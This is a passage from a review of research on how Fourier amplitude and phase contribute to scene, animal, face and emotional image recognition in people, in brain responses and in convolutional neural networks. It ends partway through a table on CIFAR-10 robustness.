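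Researchers had good reasons to suspect that people do something similar. People recognise scenes and animals very quickly. In a 1996 experiment by Thorpe, Fize and Marlot, brain activity began to differ between photographs with and without animals about 150 milliseconds after they appeared, which leaves little time for elaborate analysis. Complex cells in the visual cortex may also supply something like local amplitudes early in visual processing.

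### Effects on the next picture

Some of the evidence that people use amplitude comes from priming, in which one picture affects how quickly people respond to the next. Guyader and colleagues (2004) showed observers a picture for 10 milliseconds, then a moving pattern to mask it, and then a clear photograph of a beach or a city. The observers pressed a button as soon as they recognised the kind of scene they were looking for.

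Observers responded 18 milliseconds sooner when the first picture was an ordinary photograph of the same kind of scene as the photograph that followed than when it showed the other kind. A phase-scrambled photograph, which looks like a patch of cloud, had nearly the same effect (15 milliseconds), while a phase-only picture had almost no effect. In a second experiment, the first picture was sometimes a hybrid, with the amplitudes of a beach and the phases of a city or the reverse. Observers responded 17 milliseconds sooner when the hybrid's amplitudes matched the category of the photograph that followed, even though its phases came from the other category. This effect appeared only when the city photographs had spectra with one dominant direction, and disappeared when their spectra were strong in both directions.

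So amplitude can influence people who have no recognisable picture to go on. But it shortened responses of some 400 milliseconds by only about 4 percent, and the photograph that observers had to categorise was always intact. Guyader and colleagues had also chosen beaches and cities because their spectra are so different. The phase-only picture may have failed simply because whitening strengthens fine gratings, which people are unlikely to notice in a 10-millisecond glimpse.

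According to Loschky and Larson, Kaping and colleagues (2007) found that adapting observers to noise with roughly the spectrum of either natural or man-made scenes biased how they then categorised scenes.

### Naming scrambled scenes

Loschky and Larson suspected that the evidence for amplitude came from easy distinctions. People might be able to use amplitude to tell a natural scene from a man-made one, but not a mountain from a forest. Loschky and Larson took 256 photographs from Oliva and Torralba's collection, 32 from each of the eight categories, and scrambled the phases to five degrees. Each of 160 students saw one degree of scrambling and did one of two tasks. A photograph appeared for 24 milliseconds, followed by a grey screen and then a label, and the students answered whether the label fitted the photograph. The label was one of the eight categories in one task, and "natural" or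 "man-made" in the other.

Loschky and Larson measured sensitivity on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With intact photographs, students scored 0.97 for distinguishing natural from man-made scenes and 0.93 for distinguishing the eight categories. With fully scrambled photographs, they scored 0.53 and 0.62, so the natural/man-made distinction, supposedly the easier one, was harder.

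The reason was that students tended to call scrambled pictures natural, and 15 of 16 did so for one tall building. Loschky and Larson attribute this bias to the loss of sharp edges in scrambling, which they say people take as a sign of nature. Students correctly rejected the label "street" for heavily scrambled forests 75 percent of the time, but rejected "forest" for heavily scrambled streets only 31 percent of the time. Of the 28 possible pairs of categories, they could reliably tell apart only two in both directions: tall buildings from coasts, and tall buildings from open country. Guyader and colleagues had used essentially the first pair.

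Loschky and Larson conclude that amplitude without location is far from sufficient for people to categorise most scenes. That seems right, but the 16 students' average score of 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.05, is well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. People get some information from the amplitudes of a scrambled photograph, though far less than the model obtained from photographs in the same collection.

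Scrambling a picture's phases tests only whether amplitude alone is enough for recognition. People might still use amplitude as an extra clue when the phases are intact, which can be tested by changing the amplitude and leaving the phases as they are.

### Equalised spectra and edge noise

Researchers remove amplitude as a clue by giving every photograph in a set the same average amplitude spectrum while keeping its original phases. A classifier that uses only amplitude then can't tell the photographs apart. If people also use amplitude, they should recognise these photographs less well than the originals.

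Joubert, Rousselet and colleagues (2009), in *Rapid visual categorization of natural scene contexts with equalized amplitude spectrum*, equalised the amplitude spectra of natural and man-made scenes. Observers took somewhat longer to respond, and their accuracy fell by about 6 percent, according to Girard and Koenig-Robert (2011), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorization of Fourier-Spectrum Equalized Natural Images*. Joubert and colleagues suggest that people may use amplitude to speed up their decisions. When they also degraded the phases of the equalised pictures, accuracy hardly changed until the degradation reached 50 percent, then fell steeply to chance. As the pictures became harder to recognise, observers increasingly answered "natural", a bias Loschky and Larson had also found.

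However, accuracy may also fall after equalisation because the wrong amplitudes add noise, as they do in any swap. The gratings that make up an edge no longer cancel one another out in the blank areas around it, and the resulting noise makes the picture harder to read whether or not its original amplitudes were a clue to its category.

Gaspar and Rousselet (2009), in *How do amplitude spectra influence rapid animal detection?*, separated the two causes by swapping amplitudes among animal photographs and, separately, among photographs without animals. The swapped pictures have edge noise but keep any typical difference in amplitude between the two categories. If people had done worse on the equalised pictures because that difference was removed, they should have done better on the swapped ones. But Crouzet and Thorpe (2011), in *Low-Level Cues and Ultra-Fast Face Detection*, report that accuracy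 was similar for both.

Gaspar and Rousselet conclude that animal detection relies partly on an interaction between phase and amplitude. Editing a picture's amplitudes can therefore make it harder to recognise, even if they held no information about its category, because the phases produce clean edges only when combined with suitable amplitudes.

### Animals and stock photographs

In the 2006 experiment by Wichmann and colleagues, observers could usually pick out the animal photograph despite phase offsets of up to 120 degrees either way. The pictures came from the commercial Corel Photo Library and included 700 with animals and 700 of landscapes, plants and rocks. Nobody saw a picture twice, so memory couldn't help. Each observer did 50 trials at each of eight noise levels. A separate group of 13 saw the pictures in colour and did two or three percentage points better.

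At the highest level, with offsets of up to 180 degrees, the phases were completely random, so only the amplitudes could distinguish the pictures, and observers scored just above chance. Wichmann and colleagues attribute this to the blurry contours that remain in a scrambled picture, which run in directions similar to those in the original. Observers were told after each trial whether they had been right, so they could learn which directions went with animals. Their scores agree with Loschky and Larson's score of 0.62 in showing that people can extract a little information from amplitude alone.

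Wichmann and colleagues also tested whether phase noise does more than reduce contrast. An edge loses contrast when its gratings no longer line up, so they showed the same observers noise-free pictures with reduced contrast. Observers did better with these pictures than with noisy ones of supposedly equal edge contrast. However, the reduced-contrast pictures had somewhat too much contrast for a fair comparison. Wichmann and colleagues estimated the contrast left after phase noise from the cosine of the average offset, which is 0.5 for noise of up to 120 degrees, whereas the average of the cosines is 0.41. Some extra damage from phase noise is to be expected, because it also adds false structure to the picture, which lowering contrast does not.

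The equalisation experiments test more directly whether people use amplitude to find animals. In *Rapid animal detection in natural scenes* (2005), Wichmann, Rosas and Gegenfurtner gave every picture the same power spectrum, the average over 1,476 pictures. Observers needed to see a picture for 20 to 30 milliseconds to be right three times out of four, with or without this change.

*Classification of Natural Scenes* (Drewes, Wichmann and Gegenfurtner, 2006) examined why people detect animals more easily in some photographs than in others. The researchers trained a classifier to sort 11,000 photographs into those with and without animals from amplitude alone, and used its performance to choose 400 of them. People were faster and more accurate on the pictures that the classifier classified more accurately. When the researchers equalised the amplitude spectra, the classifier fell to chance but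 people did only slightly worse. People still did better on the same pictures as before, so something other than the amplitude spectrum must have made those pictures easy.

Wichmann, Drewes and colleagues (2010), in *Animal detection in natural scenes*, proposed that photographers cause the difference in amplitude spectra between images with and without animals. Someone who photographs an animal for a stock library usually focuses on the animal and lets the background blur. The blur weakens the fine gratings in much of the frame, and a classifier can learn to detect this change in the amplitude spectrum. The blur also separates the animal from its surroundings, which may help people find it. The spectrum would then predict how easily people find the animal, even if they don't use the spectrum to find it. In the experiments, people's performance was essentially independent of the power spectrum,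 which supported this explanation. Wichmann and colleagues concluded that people are very unlikely to use spectral differences when they detect animals quickly.

Drewes, Huebner and colleagues, in *How Natural are Natural Scenes?*, found that the upper part of Corel's animal pictures is consistently out of focus, while the centre is sharp. A classifier that used location as well as frequency and direction was 78 percent accurate on Corel and 73 percent accurate on a new collection from Tübingen. The accuracy of classification that didn't depend on the focus artefact fell further, from 74 to 62 percent. People scored 89 percent on Corel and 81 percent on Tübingen.

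Drewes and colleagues say that the artefact barely affects people, but their figures are less clear, since people lost eight points between the collections and the first classifier lost only five. The Tübingen pictures may be harder in general, or a blurred background may help people too, as the 2010 paper suggests.

In the Corel stock-photograph library, the amplitude spectrum helps to predict whether a picture contains an animal, so the claim that amplitude carries no information is still wrong. But much of the information may concern how people photograph animals, and it may not apply to pictures from an automatic camera in a forest. An accuracy figure for an amplitude classifier is always specific to a particular collection of pictures. Zhu, Drewes and Gegenfurtner (2013), in *Animal Detection in Natural Images*, later used a database without some of Corel's artefacts and recorded electrical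 brain responses similar to those in earlier reports, so at least that part of the human evidence doesn't seem to depend on Corel.

### Equalised pictures for a monkey

Girard and Koenig-Robert tested whether equalisation would slow the fastest decisions. They used saccades, which are quick jumps of the eyes. Participants saw two equalised pictures side by side and had to look at the one with an animal in it.

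A macaque that already knew the task chose correctly in 67.5 percent of trials with new pictures. It did just as well (68.4 percent) the first time it saw each pair, so it wasn't relying on memory. In an earlier study without equalisation, its accuracy with new pictures had been about 73 percent. Its fastest reliable saccades began 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, about the same as before.

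Nine people did the same task and were right 64 percent of the time, with their fastest reliable saccades at 140 milliseconds. People in an earlier study had reached 90 percent with ordinary photographs, but the drop of 26 points can't all be due to the amplitudes. Girard and Koenig-Robert had deliberately chosen difficult pictures, and most of the distractors contained a conspicuous object. Their human observers also never saw the originals. The monkey's loss of about five points is a better guide to the effect of amplitude, although the new pictures it saw also differed between the two studies.

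They then blurred the equalised pictures until only the coarsest gratings remained, up to about six cycles per picture. Five other people, who could look for as long as they liked, located the animal in 76 percent of pairs. Pictures that were easy to read in this form also tended to be easy in the saccade task, for both the monkey and the people. All the equalised pictures had the same energy at low frequencies, so the easy and hard ones must have differed in how their phases arranged that energy. The result suggests that fast recognition can use coarse shapes, which differ from the overall amplitude spectrum even though both are "low-level" information.

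Another objection to the idea that people guess a picture contains an animal because its overall statistics indicate the right kind of scene is that they should then know the kind of scene first. *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category* (Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues, 2012) tested this with saccades and found that people detected the animal before the kind of scene.

### Fast eye movements towards faces

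Faces provide the best evidence that people use amplitude. People can look towards a face within 100 to 110 milliseconds of its appearance, and they are much better at looking towards faces than towards vehicles.

In *Faces in the cloud*, Honey, Kirchner and VanRullen (2008) showed people a face and a vehicle at different contrasts and asked them to look at the one with the higher contrast. This was considerably easier when that was the face. The researchers then scrambled both pictures. For one group of observers, they randomised the phases. The fastest saccades still went disproportionately to the picture made from the face, although no face was visible. For the other group, they analysed the pictures into wavelets and scrambled each wavelet's direction without moving it. This completely removed the bias from the fastest saccades.

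Crouzet and Thorpe tested whether people also use these amplitudes when the face is visible. They used 100 photographs of faces and 100 of vehicles. A classifier using only amplitude could separate the two groups with about 85 percent accuracy. In the first experiment, eight people (including both authors) had to look at the face in some blocks and at the vehicle in others. Equalising the amplitude spectra reduced accuracy from 88.8 to 75 percent for faces and from 72.8 to 63.8 percent for vehicles, but the drop for vehicles was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

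Because edge noise could have caused this loss, they adapted Gaspar and Rousselet's swap for a second experiment with 12 people. In some trials, pictures received the amplitudes of another picture of the same kind, and in others the face and the vehicle exchanged amplitudes. Both kinds of swap produced equal edge noise, as measured by how well the phases lined up at edges.

| Source of the amplitudes | Correct when looking for the face | Correct when looking for the vehicle |
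|---|---|---|
| The picture itself | 93.8% | 73.6% |
| Another picture of the same kind | 89.8% | 64.3% |
| A picture of the other kind | 78.1% | 58.5% |

When the target was a face, giving it another face's amplitudes lowered accuracy by four percentage points, which wasn't a significant difference. Giving it a vehicle's amplitudes lowered accuracy by almost a further 12 points. Edge noise can't explain this further drop, so the observers must have been using the typical amplitudes of faces. Yet they still looked at the picture with the face's phases in 78 percent of trials, even when the amplitudes favoured the other picture, so phase influenced them more than amplitude did.

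This result appears to conflict with the studies of animals, where a within-category swap did no better than equalisation. Crouzet and Thorpe favour an explanation based on speed, in which amplitude may matter only in the earliest stage of processing. Their observers mostly took less than 200 milliseconds on average, whereas most of the averages in the 2010 animal study were above 270 milliseconds, even though that study also used saccades. However, the effect of swapping in their own study wasn't limited to the fastest saccades, which makes this explanation less convincing.

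They also consider where the pictures appeared. Each was centred 8.6 degrees to the side of where observers were looking, and people are worse at judging exact positions away from the centre of gaze. That would blur the arrangement of a face's features more than it would affect their overall size and direction. The animal study's saccade task also put pictures to the side, which again counts against this being the whole explanation. Faces may also be more alike than animals. Most have eyes, brows and a mouth that form horizontal bars at similar spacings, so faces may have a more consistent spectrum than a category that includes birds, snakes and horses.

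Crouzet and Thorpe doubt that the brain computes the spectrum of a whole scene, because a global spectrum wouldn't reveal where the face is. They think the brain more likely measures amplitudes separately in different parts of the view. If so, the face result would resemble the patch-swapping experiments of Morgan and colleagues, in which small patches looked like the image that supplied their amplitudes. Each photograph in the saccade task occupied a known part of the screen, so observers only needed to tell what kind of structure was on each side.

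### Swapped pictures at a glance

The evidence for the recognition claim comes largely from demonstrations in which viewers can study a picture with swapped amplitudes for as long as they like. In the face experiment, amplitudes from the wrong category caused about 16 more errors per 100 trials, but most responses were still correct. Rhodes and colleagues found a larger effect with the same kinds of swap on emotional scenes.

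The researchers collected 80 photographs of injuries and 80 of disgusting things, and matched each set with 80 neutral photographs. They used a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two categories by the widest possible gap. From amplitude alone, it distinguished injuries from neutral scenes with 75 percent accuracy and disgusting scenes from neutral ones with 70 percent. Ninety students then saw the original pictures, pictures given amplitudes from the same category, or pictures given amplitudes from the opposite category. Each picture appeared for 33 milliseconds, followed immediately by a masking texture, and the students judged whether the picture was aversive or neutral.

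Both kinds of swap made students much less accurate. With amplitudes from the same category, they still did somewhat better than chance. With amplitudes from the opposite category, they judged injuries no better than chance, although the difference between the two swaps wasn't significant for these pictures. The difference was clear for disgusting scenes, where students did significantly worse than chance with the opposite category's amplitudes, meaning that they tended to put the picture in the category that had supplied its amplitudes.

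Rhodes and colleagues conclude that amplitude alone contributes little and mostly matters through its interaction with phase. This fits the large loss from same-category swaps, which edge noise can explain. It fits the results for disgusting scenes less well, because people chose the wrong answer more often than the right one, and noise can only reduce them to guessing. The recognition claim failed under these conditions, because a brief glimpse of a picture with intact phases was no longer enough to judge its content correctly.

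The mask contributed a lot to this result. The same students later saw every picture again for 33 milliseconds without a mask and rated how pleasant it was. Both kinds of swap made aversive pictures seem much less unpleasant than the originals, with ratings for injuries rising from 2.1 to between 3.6 and 3.8 on a nine-point scale. But students still rated injuries and disgusting scenes as clearly more unpleasant than neutral ones, even with amplitudes from the opposite category. The category the amplitudes came from made no reliable difference to those ratings.

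## 2012 to 2026: brain responses to images with scrambled phase

Some regions of the visual brain respond more strongly to faces than to houses, and others do the reverse. Faces and houses also tend to have different amplitude spectra, so a "face region" might be responding partly to the amplitude spectrum typical of faces. To separate these explanations, researchers scramble the phases of the pictures, which removes the visible face or house but keeps the amplitude spectrum. They usually call a brain response low-level if it remains after scrambling, and attribute it to the visible object if it disappears.

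Most of these studies use one of two methods. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which shows the location of brain activity to within a few millimetres but its timing only to within several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages on the scalp, which show the timing to within milliseconds but the location only roughly.

### Scrambled faces as a control

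Rossion, Torfs and colleagues (2015), in *Fast periodic presentation of natural images reveals a robust face-selective electrophysiological response*, showed people a rapid stream of photographs in which faces appeared at regular intervals. EEG activity that repeats at the rate of the faces must reflect a difference between faces and the other pictures. Scrambling the phases of the images abolished this activity.

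Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, used the same method, showing six pictures a second, with a face as every sixth picture. In 19 adults, the face response was 1.8 microvolts for one set of photographs and 2.2 for another. With scrambled phases, the response was about 0.2 microvolts for both sets, which wasn't reliably above zero. Afterwards, the adults looked through short series of scrambled pictures, with one face in each series, and missed the face more than 99 percent of the time.

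Rekow and colleagues then showed the intact pictures to 46 infants aged two to six months. The younger half responded to faces only in the second set, which had brighter pictures, slightly larger faces and smoother backgrounds. The infants never saw scrambled versions, so the evidence that low-level differences don't explain this result comes from the adults.

These experiments show that a face's amplitude spectrum isn't enough to produce a face response, but amplitude might still contribute when the phases are intact. Bieniek, Pernet and Rousselet (2012) tested this by combining the original or scrambled phases of faces and houses with original, averaged or swapped amplitudes. In a second experiment, they varied phase and amplitude in steps of 10 percent. Eight people took part, each in two sessions. Their early EEG responses depended on phase, with almost no contribution from amplitude.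 Bieniek and colleagues still warn researchers not to stop controlling the amplitudes of their images because of this result.

Other EEG evidence is consistent with this. Rousselet, Pernet and colleagues (2008), in *Parametric study of EEG sensitivity to phase noise during face processing*, cite their own earlier finding that early responses to faces and objects still differ when all the pictures have the same amplitude spectrum.

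Scrambling has to be done carefully to work as a control. The phases of a real picture come in opposite pairs, and random phases must keep that pairing. *Top-down perceptual inference shaping the activity of early visual cortex* (2025) describes a common procedure, which randomises the phase of each component and takes the real part of the inverse transform. If a program gives the two members of a pair independent phases $\alpha$ and $\beta$, taking the real part multiplies their amplitude by

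$$\left|\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\right|$$

This factor varies randomly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.64. The spectrum keeps its overall shape, but the individual amplitudes change. Taking the random phases from the transform of a noise image preserves the amplitudes, because those phases are already paired.

### Scrambling the whole picture or a grid

Global scrambling scrambles the phase of the whole picture at once. Grid scrambling cuts the picture into windows, usually eight across and eight down, and scrambles each one separately. With that grid, each window of a 400 by 400 pixel picture measures 50 by 50 pixels.

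Global scrambling preserves 80,002 independent amplitudes, and scrambling within the 64 windows preserves almost the same number, 80,128. But each amplitude from the grid belongs to a known part of the picture, which matters a lot when the picture shows an object on a plain grey background. A blank window contains no gratings, so scrambling leaves it blank. So a grid-scrambled bottle becomes a tall, narrow patch of texture, whereas global scrambling spreads the bottle's contrast over the entire frame.

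Grid scrambling thus preserves a coarse outline, which the Fourier transform of the whole picture encodes partly in its phases. If a brain response survives grid scrambling but not whole-picture scrambling, that is evidence that rough shape and local texture matter, not that the brain uses the global amplitude spectrum. Swapping small patches gives different results from swapping whole pictures for the same reason.

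### Patterns in the ventral visual pathway

Coggan, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Category-selective patterns of neural response in the ventral visual pathway*, applied both kinds of scrambling to 180 pictures of bottles, chairs, faces, houses and shoes. Twenty-two people in an fMRI scanner saw the globally scrambled pictures first, then the grid-scrambled ones and finally the originals, so they didn't know in advance what the scrambled pictures had shown. They pressed a button whenever a red dot appeared. Another 21 people tried to name the objects.

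The researchers analysed the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the underside of the brain and is involved in recognising objects. They measured the pattern of stronger and weaker activity that each category produced there, and correlated each person's patterns with the average patterns of the other 21 people. If bottles have a distinct pattern, one person's bottle pattern should resemble other people's bottle patterns more than their chair patterns. The researchers put the correlations between all five categories in a table, and compared the table for intact pictures with the one for scrambled pictures.

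| Measure | Intact | Grid-scrambled | Globally scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects named correctly | 98.4% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| Categories with a reliably distinct pattern | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 (bottles) |
| Match with the group's table for intact pictures: group average | – | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| The same match for individuals (transformed correlations) | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.23 |

The 0.92 in the bottom row is the highest match possible given the differences between people. Grid-scrambled pictures came fairly close to it, but globally scrambled ones did not.

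Two similarity tables can match even if the underlying patterns are unrelated, because in both tables each category resembles itself most. Coggan and colleagues therefore also correlated the patterns for intact pictures directly with those for scrambled ones. The resulting tables still correlated with the original intact table, at 0.93 for grid scrambling and 0.68 for global scrambling. Areas that map the visual field might simply register where the object was, but leaving out the known ones hardly changed the group results, which were then 0.86 and 0.58.

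Coggan and colleagues conclude that the pathway is organised by basic properties of the image. The grid results support this well if "basic properties" includes rough shape. The evidence that the amplitude spectrum itself organises the pathway is much weaker. A correlation of 0.53 accounts for 28 percent of the variation in the intact table, while a correlation of 0.88 accounts for 77 percent. Global amplitude detectably influences these patterns, but most of the variation that the scrambled pictures could explain depended on location.

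### Earlier areas and the first half-second

In *Differences in selectivity to natural images in early visual areas (V1–V3)*, Coggan, Allen and colleagues (2017) tested 21 people with the same five categories and grid scrambling. V1 is the first visual area of the cortex, followed by V2 and V3. All three responded more strongly to scrambled pictures than to intact ones, although scrambled pictures are supposed to match the originals in everything these areas respond to. The difference was smaller in V3. V3 was also the only area where intact pictures produced more distinct category patterns than scrambled ones, which Coggan and colleagues interpret as the beginning of a preference for natural images.

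Another result casts doubt on the control. The similarity tables of V1 and V2 for intact pictures correlated at 0.99, but within V1 the tables for intact and scrambled pictures correlated at only 0.63. So even V1 groups the two kinds of picture differently. This is unsurprising, because each window was nearly two degrees of visual angle wide, and many V1 cells respond to smaller regions. Scrambling moves the edges within a window, and these cells can respond to the change. A difference between the responses to intact and scrambled pictures therefore doesn't have to come from recognition.

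EEG shows how long the similarity lasts. In *The Role of Visual and Semantic Properties*, Coggan, Baker and Andrews (2016) showed people images of bottles, faces and houses for 400 milliseconds each. They analysed recordings from 19 people, looking for patterns across 64 electrodes that distinguished the categories.

| Pictures | Patterns appear | Most distinct | Last until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80 ms | 150 ms | at least 800 ms |
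| Grid-scrambled | 80 ms | 110 ms | 400–500 ms |
| Globally scrambled | 100 ms | 190 ms | 300 ms |

Until about 120 milliseconds, the patterns for grid-scrambled pictures matched those for intact ones about as well as the noise in the data allowed. For globally scrambled pictures, this held only until about 100 milliseconds, and the match was reliable for just 4 percent of the time the picture was on screen. This brief match is consistent with Bieniek and colleagues' finding that amplitude contributes almost nothing to early responses.

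Coggan and colleagues attribute the later activity mainly to the object's meaning. They acknowledge that it could instead depend on edges and other combinations of features that scrambling destroys. Responses to a picture of an unfamiliar, meaningless shape with sharp edges would help distinguish these explanations.

### Seeing objects in scrambled pictures

People sometimes see an object in a scrambled picture, and their guesses about it can be right. In *Cortical and subcortical signatures of conscious object recognition* (2021), Levinson, Podvalny and colleagues scanned 25 people in a powerful fMRI scanner while showing them very faint pictures of faces, animals, houses and man-made objects. They adjusted the contrast so that each person would recognise about half of the intact pictures. After each picture, participants chose one of the four categories and said whether they had seen an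 object.

Participants reported seeing an object in 48 percent of intact pictures and 28 percent of scrambled ones. When they reported seeing an object in a scrambled picture, they chose the category of the original photograph 61.7 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. When they reported seeing nothing, they chose correctly 27.7 percent of the time, which wasn't reliably above chance. Across all the scrambled pictures, they were correct about 37 percent of the time.

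A classifier could also identify the source category of scrambled pictures from brain activity. It succeeded in all but one of the cortical regions whose activity had differed between recognised and unrecognised objects, but in none of the regions below the cortex. The regions where it succeeded included parts of the frontal lobe and the default-mode network, a group of areas that usually become less active during visual tasks. Levinson and colleagues suggest that the brain uses these areas to infer what an ambiguous picture shows, and sometimes infers an object that isn't there.

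However, the classifier may have identified something narrower than category. The scrambled pictures came from a randomly chosen photograph in each category. *Spontaneous slow cortical potentials and brain oscillations independently influence conscious visual perception* (2025) describes a set with the same four categories and five photographs in each, only one of which has a scrambled version. With one texture per category, a classifier can succeed by telling four textures apart, even if they have nothing in common with other faces or houses. A fairer test would train the classifier on some scrambled faces and test it on others.

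The participants had also seen the pictures in earlier tasks, so they may have learned to associate a texture with an answer. Because their answers partly followed the source category, the classifier may have picked up the object they thought they saw. Levinson and colleagues checked whether the classifier was decoding participants' answers, but they did this with unrecognised intact pictures, not scrambled ones.

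### Emotional pictures

Brain responses to emotional and neutral scenes differ within about 200 milliseconds, and some researchers have suggested that differences in the scenes' Fourier amplitude might allow a first, rough distinction between them. Rhodes and colleagues showed that this is possible in principle with a classifier that used only amplitude, though they didn't record brain activity. The classifier mistook 30 percent of neutral pictures for injuries and 20 percent of injuries for neutral pictures. They chose its settings using the same pictures they tested it on, which can slightly inflate accuracy, but many other settings gave similar results.

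Their viewers relied on amplitude much less than the classifier did. On a nine-point scale of how intense a picture felt, intact pictures of injuries scored 7.6. They scored 5.6 with amplitudes from other injuries and 5.8 with amplitudes from neutral scenes. If viewers had judged intensity from the typical amplitudes of injuries, the neutral amplitudes should have lowered the score more than the injury amplitudes did. Neutral scenes scored 3.9 when intact, about 4.1 with neutral amplitudes and 4.6 with aversive ones, so amplitude may have had a small effect.

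Scrambling also preserves average brightness, a simpler cue. Yilmaz, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2025), in *An fMRI study of crossmodal emotional congruency*, showed 21 people happy and sad paintings, intact or scrambled, sometimes with happy or sad music. The happy paintings had an average brightness of 163 out of 255, and the sad ones 89. The scrambled versions kept this difference, so they weren't emotionally neutral.

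People rated paintings as more beautiful when the music matched the painting's emotion, and this effect depended on whether the painting was intact or scrambled. Brightness and overall colour can't explain the difference, because they were the same in both versions. Yilmaz and colleagues attribute it to the painting's meaning, but scrambling also removes every visible shape, so the experiment can't separate the effect of meaning from the pleasure of seeing a structured picture.

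### What a decodable difference proves

One explanation for the patterns that survive scrambling is that category regions respond partly to image statistics. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* (2026) supports a version of this explanation. Researchers trained neural networks to predict each region's responses, using images that excluded its preferred category. Most of the model neurons still preferred that category, which suggests that they respond to structure it shares with other images. That structure could be shapes or edges, so the result doesn't show that amplitude is responsible.

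Image statistics are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Roles of Category, Shape, and Spatial Frequency* (2020), regions selective for animals or tools kept their preferences when the animal and tool images had similar overall statistics. Category information also survives large changes in amplitude. In *Spatial frequency preferences of representations of indoor and natural scene categories* (2025), a classifier could identify a scene's category from activity in three scene-selective regions when the picture contained only its coarse gratings or only its fine ones.

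Another explanation is that scrambled pictures leave traces in brain activity that observers don't use. Coggan and colleagues' naming test seems to support this, since people named less than 1 percent of globally scrambled objects. But naming an object without options is hard, and people can do better when they choose from a list, as they did with Loschky and Larson's scrambled scenes. Some observers may therefore use these cues, although most people evidently get little from them. Both explanations could be true, because a brain region can respond to an image statistic that doesn't affect what the person reports.

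Brain activity evoked by a picture can't contain more information about the picture's category than the picture does. So if a classifier can distinguish scrambled bottles from scrambled shoes using the brain activity of people who don't know what they are looking at, the scrambled pictures must still differ by category. This is further evidence against the no-information claim. It also makes the phrase "in the absence of categorical information" in the title of Coggan and colleagues' ventral-pathway study misleading, because the pictures had lost their recognisable content but kept some information about their category.

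A classifier can identify an object from activity in a brain region that does not represent what the object is. For example, if all the bottles in an experiment stand upright, a classifier can identify them from an area that responds to vertical bars, and it might then label a picket fence as a bottle. To show that a region's activity contributes to recognition, researchers would need to find that the activity predicts people's answers to the same picture, or that disrupting it changes those answers.

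A failure to decode a category doesn't prove that the brain lacks the information. When participants in Levinson and colleagues' study reported seeing no object in an intact picture, they still chose the right category 32 percent of the time, reliably above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Their brains must have registered something about the category, yet the classifier could not decode it in any of the widespread regions where it had succeeded with scrambled pictures.

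## 2017 to 2026: how neural networks depend on amplitude

People usually recognise a photograph after someone has changed its amplitudes, but a neural network trained to label photographs may not. Training adjusts the network to match the labels on a set of example pictures, so it can come to rely on any statistic that helps predict those labels, whether or not people use it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) suggests that perhaps the simplest explanation of why networks fail on slightly altered pictures is that nothing in their training requires them to be robust.

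In one experiment on handwritten digits, the location of a single pixel revealed the correct label. Networks trained on these images did badly once the pixel was removed. Amplitude rarely reveals the label so completely, but in the Corel photo library, the blurred backgrounds behind animals left a trace in the amplitude spectrum. A network trained on Corel could learn to detect that trace instead of the animals.

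### How a convolutional network can measure amplitude

The design of convolutional networks also makes amplitude easy to use. Each layer slides small filters across the picture and records how well each spot matches them. Suppose that a network squares the responses $y$ to one filter and averages them over the whole picture. By Parseval's theorem, the result is

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{h,w}y(h,w)^2=\frac{1}{(HW)^2}\sum_{u,v}|F(u,v)|^2\,|K(u,v)|^2$$

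where $K$ is the transform of the filter. The picture's phases have dropped out. What remains is a weighted sum of its power at each frequency, the same kind of score that a computer can use to tell coasts from tall buildings.

Most real networks set negative responses to zero instead of squaring them, and they stack many layers before averaging, so phase can affect the result too. But many, including the widely used ResNet-50, still average over the whole picture just before computing the output.

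Yin and colleagues also found that networks can learn from pictures that people can barely make out. They trained and tested networks on filtered photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. Accuracy was above 30 percent when the pictures looked like simple blobs of colour, and about 50 percent when only very fine, almost invisible gratings remained. Guessing would give 0.1 percent. This shows that networks can use cues that people don't notice, but it isn't evidence about amplitude alone, because the remaining gratings kept their phases.

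### Tests on filtered images, 2017 to 2019

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) tested whether networks depend on the Fourier statistics of their training pictures. One of their two filters removed the fine gratings, and the other removed a random tenth of all gratings. Both filters multiply each Fourier coefficient by one or zero, so the remaining gratings keep their phases.

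They used CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories. Here the first filter kept 377 of the 1,024 coefficients. A network with 200 layers made these errors:

| Training pictures | Error on unfiltered pictures | Error without fine gratings | Error without random gratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Without fine gratings | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
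| Without random gratings | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on pictures without fine gratings misclassified only 7.1 percent of them, so the filtered pictures still contained most of the information needed to classify them. The network trained on ordinary pictures failed more than three times as often because filtering had changed the pictures' statistics. A network with 92 layers did about as badly, so extra depth hardly helped. The effect was similar but milder on photographs of house numbers, where removing the fine gratings raised the error rate from 1.9 to 8.3 percent.

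Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface statistics rather than abstract concepts. The table is better evidence that networks learn surface statistics than that they don't learn abstract concepts. A network could have learned what a horse looks like and still make mistakes when an unfamiliar filter changes the input to every layer. The comparison with people is also informal, because Jo and Bengio printed examples to show that the filtered objects were recognisable but didn't test any observers.

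Some of the damage that Yin and colleagues studied is a cleaner test of amplitude. Lower contrast and Gaussian blur both leave phases alone, apart from rounding. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, averaged over five strengths of each change:

| Pictures | Ordinary training | Training with added noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 96.3% | 93.7% | 96.9% |
| Lower contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 95.3% |
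| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 88.4% |

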